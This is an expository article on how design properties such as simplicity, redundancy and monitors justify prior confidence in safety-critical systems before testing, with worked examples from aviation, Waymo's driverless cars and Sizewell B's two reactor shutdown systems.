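# Which design properties justify confidence in a system before it is tested

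## Why some confidence must come before testing

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls or the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Regulators have to decide whether to let such a system into service before it has a service record, using test results and what engineers can tell them about the design. Prior confidence is the probability an assessor gives, before testing or operation, to the claim that a system meets a stated safety level. For many products it hardly matters, because use soon corrects a bad guess. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives the example of infantry rifles, whose reliability is simply a record of how often they have failed. Learning a reactor's reliability this way would be unacceptable, because the failures could kill people.

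### How far testing reaches

Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate, because a fault produces an error whenever the right circumstances arise, and those circumstances arise unpredictably. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, therefore ties a program's failure rate to the chance that circumstances in operation will activate one of its faults. Testing tends to miss faults that need a very unusual combination of inputs.

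If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) for small p. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So a tester who sees no failures in about 3/p trials can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than p, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The same rule applies to hours of running if p is the failure rate per hour. For 99% confidence, the figure is 4.6/p. A single failure during the test raises the 95% figure to about 4.7/p.

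Testing is feasible for modest reliability targets. A reactor's shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. A target of one failure in a thousand demands takes 3,000 simulated demands without a failure, and one in ten thousand takes 30,000. Rushby puts the practical limit of this kind of testing at about one in ten thousand, and notes that engineers have tested a reactor protection system this way.

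The rule also has conditions that are easy to break. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists them: the test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in later use, the testers must catch every failure, and the outcome of one trial must not depend on earlier trials. The paper describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Testing without a jammer would not have revealed this dependence, however long the program ran without failure.

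### The billion-hour target

Safety requirements for airliners can be far too strict to confirm by testing. Under American and European rules, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". The regulators' guidance explains this as so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, shows how to turn that phrase into a number.

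A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, logs about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten failure conditions that could bring the aircraft down, there are 100 dangerous conditions. Each has 10 million hours in which to occur, which makes a billion hours of exposure. For the fleet to avoid a catastrophe over its lifetime, each condition can occur no more than about once in a billion hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

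Meeting these allowances does not guarantee that a fleet will avoid catastrophe. If every failure condition used up its whole allowance, the fleet would suffer one catastrophe on average, and the chance of none would be only about 37%. Lloyd and Tye, who published the calculation in 1982, acknowledged this and considered one event in "30 odd years" close to "virtually never", in a passage that Ladkin quotes in *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (2024). European regulators reached the same allowance from accident records. Earlier aircraft had about one serious accident per million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. The regulators divided that rate among 100 conditions, which allowed each condition one per billion hours. Their guidance document, *AMJ25.1309*, says that they assumed the number of conditions "arbitrarily".

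So the target is a round number, meant to aid engineering judgement. Its assumptions are also out of date. Rushby points out that recent aircraft types are produced in the thousands and fly more hours per year than the calculation assumes.

Testing alone would take too long to show that a system averages no more than one failure per billion hours. A single test rig would need about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours, and even with no failures, the result would support only 63% confidence that the system meets the target. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand rigs running in parallel would need 342 years. If the target were ten times easier, they would still need 34 years, which is longer than most manufacturers would be willing to wait.

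### The arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 argued that using tests more cleverly would not close this gap. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined the two most promising ways around it.

One approach was to extrapolate from test results. Testers find a bug, programmers fix it, the failure rate drops, and a statistical model projects the trend forward to estimate the reliability of the final version. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs a second. But each remaining bug causes failures more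 rarely than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The other way to avoid testing for very rare failures was redundancy, the use of two or more subsystems, called channels, that can each do the same safety job, so that the system survives if one fails. Suppose that three separately written programs each err on one input in a million, and that the system follows the majority. If their errors are independent, two of them will err together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers then don't have to test for anything that rare, because they can measure each program's error rate separately and multiply.

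Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. They don't in a common-cause failure, where a single fault, event or mistaken assumption defeats several channels at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at one input a second, the three-program system has about a one in a hundred million chance of failing in an hour if errors are independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

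Butler and Finelli's strongest argument is that testers cannot practically check whether redundant programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, someone who tested the system for a century would most likely see no joint failure and would conclude that the programs were independent. To rule out joint failures at the rate that matters, the tester has to run the whole system for as long as the original reliability target requires. Redundancy may well have made the system safer, but it has not reduced the testing needed.

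*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also considered arguments from good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence reached a limit as the requirement became stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but often still several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications demanded. Society could then keep such systems out of service, accept them with limited confidence, or set a weaker requirement and admit that this is a political decision about acceptable risk. Littlewood had been raising the problem since the 1980s, when, as Strigini (2025) recalls, he began asking how Airbus had turned the 10⁻⁹ requirement into a "claimed fact".

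Later readers often misread the paper as fixing a numerical ceiling on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in ten thousand demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. What can be demonstrated depends heavily on how fast a tester can work through the demands. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day, and taking a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach their one-in-a-billion level. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so its testing cannot be shortened this way. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this helps, but confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on whatever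 decides whether each output was correct.

### What a test adds to a prior belief

If testing cannot fully justify confidence in a claim, part of the justification must come from another source, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. The odds on a claim after seeing some evidence are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

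Suppose a reactor's shutdown system is either good, failing on one demand in 10,000, or bad, failing on one in 100, and it passes 300 test demands without a failure. A good system would do this 97% of the time and a bad one 4.9% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 20. An assessor who began at even odds is now at 20 to 1, or a 95% probability that the system is good. One who began at 90%, or 9 to 1, is now above 99%. But one who began at 5% is now at about 51%, which is too low to justify running the reactor.

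All three assessors saw the same test, and by the 3/p rule all three can report 95% confidence that the system fails on no more than one demand in 100. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this classical confidence from a Bayesian probability. Classical confidence means that if the failure rate were worse than the bound, a clean result would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. The Bayesian probability is how likely the failure rate is to meet the bound, given the test and everything known beforehand. A regulator deciding whether to switch a system on needs the Bayesian probability, which cannot be calculated without a prior.

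The same rule can be applied to the airliner target. Suppose the good system has one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the bad one has a hundred times as many, and a million-hour test, which would take 114 years on one rig, finds no failures. The likelihood ratio is then 1.10. An assessor who began 90% confident that the system was good ends at 91%, and one who began at 50% ends at 52%. In this range, even a very long test without failures barely changes an assessor's belief, so nearly all of the confidence justified at the end must have been justified before the test began.

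This makes the conclusion depend heavily on the prior, and a real assessor must consider more possibilities than one good system and one bad one. Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are few or absent, conclusions are very sensitive to details of the prior that nobody can justify. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable prior that fits the few beliefs an assessor can defend, then updates it on the test results.

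Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect regard probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion, and would rather have better working practices. The worry is fair, since a made-up prior can make a hunch look like a calculation. But engineers who leave out the number still have to make the judgement. DO-178B, for many years the guidelines for airborne software, set 65 objectives for software whose failure would be hazardous and 66 for software whose failure would be catastrophic. Rushby observes that the corresponding failure rates are about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour, and that the main difference in the work is a more thorough kind of test coverage. Relying on the guidelines therefore requires a belief that this extra work reduces the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred, for which the guidelines gave no argument.

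### What might justify the prior

Designers offer several properties as grounds for confidence. Simplicity keeps a component small enough for people to analyse everything it can do. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call such a component "possibly perfect" when, after enough analysis, it may contain no fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Redundancy can make a system more reliable than any of its channels, though failures with a common cause limit the gain. A monitor is a separate component that watches another and raises an alarm or forces a safe state. A new system that closely resembles a proven predecessor can draw on that predecessor's service record, and Downer attributes airliners' good record to this resemblance. Mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it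 must and must not do, for every input, not just those tested.

How much confidence each of these properties justifies in a particular system depends on the answers to four questions, which apply to both a reactor's shutdown circuit and a language model.

1. Which failures does the property exclude or make rarer, and how? A second engine keeps an aircraft flying when the first one breaks, and does nothing for an aircraft with empty tanks. Without a mechanism of this kind, the property is only a good sign.

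2. Can an assessor confirm that the property is there without running the system? Anyone with the right training can read a short program or check a proof. Independence between two programs is another matter, as Butler and Finelli found. If only long operation can reveal a property, it cannot support confidence before operation.

3. How have past systems with the property turned out? Zhao and colleagues would start from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that really did prove free of safety faults, and then shade it downward for doubts about the data. Often the data do not exist. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

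4. What would defeat it? Two channels may share a sensor, and a flawless proof may start from the wrong specification. The assessor has to look for such defeaters before the system enters service, and any that remain possible must lower the prior, because no affordable test will bring it back up.

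## Self-driving cars: how many test miles a justified prior saves

An obvious safety target for self-driving cars is to do at least as well as human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

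By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than human drivers' takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to compare injury rates. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

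This calculation does not take the car's design into account. Zhao and colleagues redid it with conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor use what engineers know about the car before the road test.

### What the assessor has to state

The method needs three numbers. The first is the engineering goal, ε, which is the death rate the developers aim for. In the worked example it is a hundred times lower than the human rate, or about one death in 9.2 billion miles. The second, θ, is the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets this goal, before any testing on public roads. The third is a floor, the lowest death rate that any car could achieve with present technology. The floor is above zero because a tyre can burst at speed however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles for illustration.

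Other Bayesian methods require a complete prior, with a probability for every possible death rate. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a Gamma distribution, a smooth curve set by two parameters. An assessor can update it easily by adding the number of dangerous events to one parameter and the distance driven to the other.

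But a smooth curve can imply far more than the assessor believes. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers, and fits an exponential, the simplest curve in the family, to that belief, the curve puts the chance that the car is worse than human drivers at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This almost rules out the possibility that the road test was supposed to check, even though the assessor meant to leave a 10% doubt.

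### The least favourable prior

To find the least favourable prior, suppose that the claim is "the death rate is no higher than p" and that the car has driven n miles without a death. A car with a lower death rate is more likely to have such a record.

The prior that gives the lowest final confidence places all of θ, the belief that the car meets its goal, at ε, where the car only just meets it, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the car only just fails the claim. Moving any of θ below ε would raise the confidence, because a better car is more likely to produce the clean record. Moving any of the 1 − θ to between ε and p would also raise it, because that belief would then count in favour of the claim. So would moving it further above p, because a clean record is stronger evidence against a worse car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability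 of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that no other prior consistent with these beliefs gives a lower confidence.

With only two possibilities left, the odds on the claim start at θ/(1 − θ), and n miles without a death multiply them by a likelihood ratio of about e^((p − ε)n). If the assessor wants to finish with confidence c, the number of miles needed is

n ≈ ln[ (c/(1 − c)) ÷ (θ/(1 − θ)) ] / (p − ε).

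For 95% confidence, the final odds have to be 19 to 1. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at 9 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 2.1. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.1, about 0.75, by p − ε, which is 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, gives 69 million miles. An assessor with θ = 0.1 starts at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

| Prior confidence θ | Miles needed without a death | Time for 100 cars |
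|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million | 22 years |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 12.5 years |
| 0.8 | 144 million | 6.6 years |
| 0.9 | 69 million | 3.2 years |
| 0.95 | none | none |

The prior saves miles once θ exceeds 0.49, the value at which the conservative method and the RAND calculation require the same number of miles. Below that, an assessor who states their doubt honestly needs a longer test. At θ = 0.95, the assessor already has the required confidence and doesn't need a road test to make the decision. If the requirement were 99% confidence, the same assessor would need 153 million test miles.

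The formula also shows that the required mileage depends much less on the hundredfold goal than on θ. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is ten times safer than human drivers needs 76 million miles, compared with 69 million for the hundredfold goal. If the goal is twice as safe, the assessor needs 137 million, half the RAND figure. This is encouraging because arguing that a car is probably twice as safe as people is far easier than arguing that it is probably a hundred times as safe.

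As the claim p approaches the goal ε, the two cars in the least favourable prior become almost identical, and telling them apart takes ever more miles. With θ = 0.9, the conservative method needs more miles than the RAND method for any claim within about a third of the goal. If the claim is stricter than the goal, no mileage is enough. The assessor has said only that the car probably achieves ε, so every car in the least favourable prior can have a rate worse than the claim. The claim then starts with zero probability, which a clean record cannot raise.

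These distances are long because the target is strict. Zhao and colleagues also consider vehicles for restricted sites such as farms, where the claim is one failure in 1,000 miles and the goal is one in 10,000. An assessor with θ = 0.9 then needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles.

### What one death does

The probability that a car with death rate x has exactly one fatal crash in n miles is proportional to x(1 − x)^(n − 1). An almost perfect car would hardly ever have one, so a fatal crash is the strongest evidence against the best cars. The least favourable prior therefore moves the probability θ from the engineering goal down to the physical floor, where a fatal crash is least likely.

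Under the 2019 paper's formula, an assessor with θ = 0.9 needs 1.56 billion miles in total after one death to claim parity with human drivers, about 22 times the distance for a clean record. The classical rule requires about 435 million miles. An assessor who carelessly kept the prior for a clean record would get 496 million miles, which is too low given their stated beliefs.

Most of the increase comes from the floor, which had no effect while the record was clean. If the floor were one death in 10¹² miles instead of one in 10¹⁵, the total would fall to about 920 million miles. So an assessor who could safely ignore the floor before the crash has to justify it carefully afterwards.

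Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found an even harsher case for a different claim, that a program will handle a given number of future demands without failing. If the assessor has stated only how likely the failure probability is to fall below one threshold, a single failure reduces the confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. They defend this result because the stated beliefs allow for the program being almost completely unreliable. The remedy is to state more beliefs beforehand, in particular that the program is very probably reliable but not perfect. That seems right, though an assessor who expects occasional failures must then justify a more detailed prior.

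### What could justify 90%

The arithmetic does not show that θ = 0.9 is justified for any car. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues called the problem of justifying such strong priors unsolved, and in 2020 they still listed it as needing investigation.

A self-driving car relies on trained models, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than instructions written by designers. Engineers cannot check such a model against its requirements as they would an ordinary program. Zhao and colleagues therefore look for confidence in a separate safety subsystem with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. This subsystem may not need machine learning, in which case engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

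A made-up example shows why this could work. Suppose the driving software gets into a potentially fatal situation once in 10 million miles, and the subsystem fails to rescue the car once in 1,000 such situations. There would then be one death in 10 billion miles, which meets the hundredfold goal. Both rates can be tested. By the 3/p rule, testing the first takes about 30 million miles with a human ready to take over, and testing the second takes about 3,000 simulated emergencies.

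The multiplication holds only if the simulated emergencies resemble the ones that the driving software causes. Zhao and colleagues point out that every update to that software changes which emergencies occur. A subsystem that copes well with the mistakes of last year's software may do worse with this year's, even if the subsystem hasn't changed.

The other source of confidence is the history of similar systems that passed similar checks, but a strict safety goal makes that history hard to collect. To learn whether an earlier model met a goal of one death in 9.2 billion miles, an assessor would need that model alone to drive about 27 billion miles without a death. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so a popular model could build up such a record, but no driverless fleet is close to it. Even a goal of being ten times safer than human drivers would require 2.7 billion miles from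 each earlier model.

The more modest goal of being twice as safe has better support, because a computer does not drink or get tired. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. These shares overlap, and a drunk driver's crash may have another cause, so removing all three would prevent at most about half of the deaths. That makes the goal plausible but does not justify a prior of 90%, because the software may cause crashes that people would avoid, and an assessor has to find out how many.

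### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is about 200 times as far as the Google fleet in the RAND study had driven, and almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock required.

The company compares its crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury (183, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated.

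Because a company's own figures invite suspicion, it helps that the crash reports behind these are public and that an outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has done a similar comparison. The institute took the reports that driverless companies filed between 2021 and 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that did not belong in the comparison. It published the result under the title *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

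Waymo's figures cover surface streets, not motorways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Within those conditions, the gap between three serious crashes and 58 is so wide that the assessor's prior hardly matters, and even someone who began at θ = 0.1 should be convinced.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its cars have, however, been involved in fatal collisions. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. NBC Bay Area reported that this was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and that nobody was blaming the Waymo.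 *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports another fatal collision in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

Whether to count the San Francisco death makes a large difference. There is good reason to leave it out, since no driving software could have prevented it, but an assessor who does so should also lower the human rate of 1.09, which includes many people who died the same way. Counting it in full seems unfair to Waymo, because only one of the several vehicles in the crash was a Waymo.

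Suppose an assessor thinks a car is equally likely to be ten times safer than human drivers or exactly as dangerous. If no relevant death occurs in the 271.3 million miles, the odds that the car is safer are multiplied by about 14, and the assessor's confidence that it is safer rises from 50% to 93%. If one relevant death occurs, the odds are multiplied by only 1.4, and that confidence rises to 59%.

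### Can commoner events stand in for deaths?

During supervised testing, developers record disengagements, when the human driver takes over from the software. These happen more often than deaths, so they can seem a more practical way to judge safety. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests. The best models predicted a typical gap of 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next one.

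They consider this useful for planning tests but unsuitable for judging safety. Nervous drivers take over unnecessarily, and inattentive ones miss real dangers. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less, so disengagements could fall partly because supervision has got worse. A falling trend also cannot show that the latest update was an improvement.

Serious injuries are a much better stand-in for deaths, because they are themselves harm and have overlapping causes. If fatal crashes made up the same share of serious crashes for Waymo as for human drivers, deaths would also be down by about 95%. Nobody has yet driven far enough to check that share. One reason to expect it to be no higher than for human drivers is that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child reported minor injuries, according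 to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. An academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* argued that a faster car would have done much more harm.

### Faults that only the road revealed

Waymo bases its decisions to release software on a safety case, not on its crash record. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Waymo says that each new version has to meet acceptance criteria covering the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates it. It uses road data as a check afterwards. The published description gives no probability that an assessor could use as θ.

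This process has missed some serious faults. In December 2025, Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Waymo had recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because their software had driven them past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. The problem continued after the recall. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan, who replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

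An emergency-stop subsystem would probably have done nothing here, since no collision was about to happen. The car broke a rule that exists because a child might step out. A verified subsystem justifies confidence only about the dangers its designers built it to detect. An assessor who sets θ = 0.9 because of such a subsystem therefore has to ask what share of possible deaths those dangers account for.

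During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos blocked the streets at once, and the company had to suspend its service, KQED reports. The incident casts doubt on an assumption behind both the RAND calculation and the conservative one, that each mile is an independent trial with the same risk. Cars that share software can all fail together when conditions change, so a million miles driven by a fleet in good conditions may provide much less information than a million independent miles would. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can significantly change conservative results.

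Software updates raise a similar problem. Waymo pools the 271.3 million miles from many software versions because splitting them would leave too little data on each. Using the total as evidence for the current version requires a separate argument that it is no worse than the old ones. Zhao and colleagues provide a calculation for that argument.

### How much comes from design

When Zhao and colleagues published their analysis in 2020, Waymo had driven about 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Even with no deaths, that distance would have raised their optimistic assessor's confidence that driverless cars would kill fewer people from 90% to just under 92%. Almost all of that confidence had to come from other sources, such as the design, simulation or less serious crashes.

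How much a justified prior helps today depends on the kind of harm. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people comes almost entirely from the road, so it would hold even if the design arguments were poor. Confidence that they also kill fewer people still depends heavily on reasoning about the design, because the miles driven so far are not enough to establish it. Waymo points out that its cars avoid speeding, drunkenness and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. It also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, and the injury record makes them more believable. But the reconstructions include only crashes that people caused, so they cannot show how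 often the software would cause a fatal crash itself.

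## Sizewell B: a simple shutdown system beside a complex one

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, is Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor. It began generating electricity in February 1995, according to ONR (2025), the country's nuclear regulator. It has two emergency shutdown systems, and either can shut down the reactor on its own. One runs a large computer program, and the other is a much simpler set of fixed circuits. The difficulty of assessing this pair in the early 1990s led to a method for calculating how much confidence a simple design can justify before it enters service.

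### The two systems

The primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and about as much configuration data. An average novel has about 10,000 lines, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study for the government's nuclear safety advisers. Four copies of the equipment run identical software and vote on each action. This protects the reactor if one copy breaks down, but not if the program contains a mistake, because all four copies share it.

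Much of the program does things other than shut down the reactor. For example, it tests the hardware and manages the four copies when one is out of action. The designers also made the program configurable so that later power stations could reuse it, which made it harder to analyse.

Some of this complexity improves safety. Canada's CANDU reactors had used computers in their shutdown systems since the early 1980s. In 288 computer-years of operation, every computer failure was safe, meaning it made an unnecessary shutdown more likely, not a missed one. About a quarter of the failures in the systems' conventional parts were potentially unsafe. Littlewood and colleagues attribute the difference largely to features such as continuous self-testing.

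The secondary protection system at Sizewell does not depend on software and does far less than the primary one. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, ministers expected the primary system to protect against all faults and the secondary system only against "the less unlikely faults". For the first 30 minutes of an emergency, the two systems are mainly responsible for safety, and the operators cannot override a shutdown.

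### The argument over the software

Nuclear Electric, which was building the station, could not load fuel until the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, had approved a safety case for both systems. Hansard (1990) gives December 1993 as the planned loading date.

The inspectorate did not believe anyone could calculate the reliability of such software from its design, so it used a "special case procedure". *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) explains the procedure from the regulator's side. Hansard's *Sizewell B* lists its main requirements as excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. In 1991, the inspectorate judged that software meeting every part of the procedure could support a claim of about one failure in 10,000 demands. It thought demonstrating a claim of one in 100,000 would be impracticable.

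The Independent reported that the government's nuclear safety advisers feared that such a complex program would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system would not be a sufficient backup. It also reported that the British Computer Society, in an open letter to the inspectorate, called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program and suggested upgrading the hard-wired system. In March 1993, the inspectorate replied that the letter raised no new safety issues, and in October its assessment was still unfinished, according to Hansard (1993).

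For the primary system, the inspectorate eventually accepted a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, or one failure in 1,000 demands, which was ten times the limit it had set in 1991. The figure for the secondary system was 10⁻⁴.

The weaker target was much easier to test. A simulated demand took about five minutes on Sizewell's test equipment, according to Littlewood and colleagues, so the 4,600 failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence in 10⁻³ would take 16 days. The same confidence in 10⁻⁴ would take 160 days, and in 10⁻⁵ more than four years. After a program is changed, the only safe course is often to treat it as new and start the tests again.

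If the two systems failed independently, both would fail on one demand in ten million (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴), but nobody could show that their failures were independent. Littlewood, who had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, later found a different pair of probabilities that an assessor can multiply.

### Multiplying a failure by an imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby call the complex channel A and the simple one B. They describe A by the usual measure, the probability pA that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. They describe B by its probability of imperfection, pB, which is the chance that it contains any design fault that would ever make it miss a necessary shutdown. A perfect channel in this sense may still have harmless faults.

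On any demand, A either works or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect. If A works, the reactor shuts down whatever the state of B. If A fails and B is perfect, B shuts the reactor down. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

The two sides are not equal because an imperfect B would probably still cope with most demands. Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for this and assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The right-hand side can then be split in two:

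P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

The last term is pB. The term before it is simply pA, because a fault somewhere in B does not affect whether A can handle the next demand. So

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

Two failure rates cannot be multiplied like this because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in ten is hard, and each channel fails on 1% of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying the rates gives a joint failure once in a million. But both channels fail on 1% × 1% of hard demands, or one in 10,000. Since a tenth of all demands are hard, the channels fail together once in 100,000 demands. When one channel fails, the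 demand must be a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Whether B contains a fault does not depend on the demand, because any fault was already there when the demand arrived. A hard demand may well expose a fault in B, but the bound already allows for this by assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

Whether B is faulty is already settled, but it can still be given a probability. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this kind of probability with two urns. One urn holds every demand the reactor could make, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other holds every version of B that comparable teams could have built with the same methods, with a black ball for each faulty version. Building B is like drawing one ball from the second urn, and each emergency is like drawing one from the first.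 The colour of one ball does not affect the colour of the other.

### Faults that defeat both systems

The derivation assumes that pA and pB are known. A real assessor is unsure of both, and some reasons for doubt may apply to both. For example, if A fails during testing, the assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the reactor, and so trust B less.

Suppose the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the engineers understood the reactor well. If they did, pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.002. If not, both figures are nine times as high. On average, pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², which multiply to 10⁻⁵. But the average of the two possible products is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, so multiplying the averages makes the system look safer than the assessor believes it is.

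Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding an allowance, C, for the probability of a common cause such as a mistaken requirement. They assume that the system would then be certain to fail. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻². The probability of failure per demand is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of this comes from C, which improving either channel does not reduce.

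| pA | pB | pA × pB | Bound when C = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 (no confidence in B) | 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |

Most of the benefit comes from becoming 99% confident that the simple channel, B, is perfect. Beyond that, making the product a thousand times smaller only halves the bound. Engineers would probably do more good by spending money on looking for faults that could affect both channels than on further analysis of B.

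The value of C depends on convention as much as evidence. British assessors commonly apply a claim limit, which caps the reliability anyone may claim for a system, however good the evidence. The usual limit is around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly put the chance of a genuine common-cause failure as low as 10⁻⁷, but they use 10⁻⁵ because C also has to cover any remaining link between the assessor's doubts about A and B.

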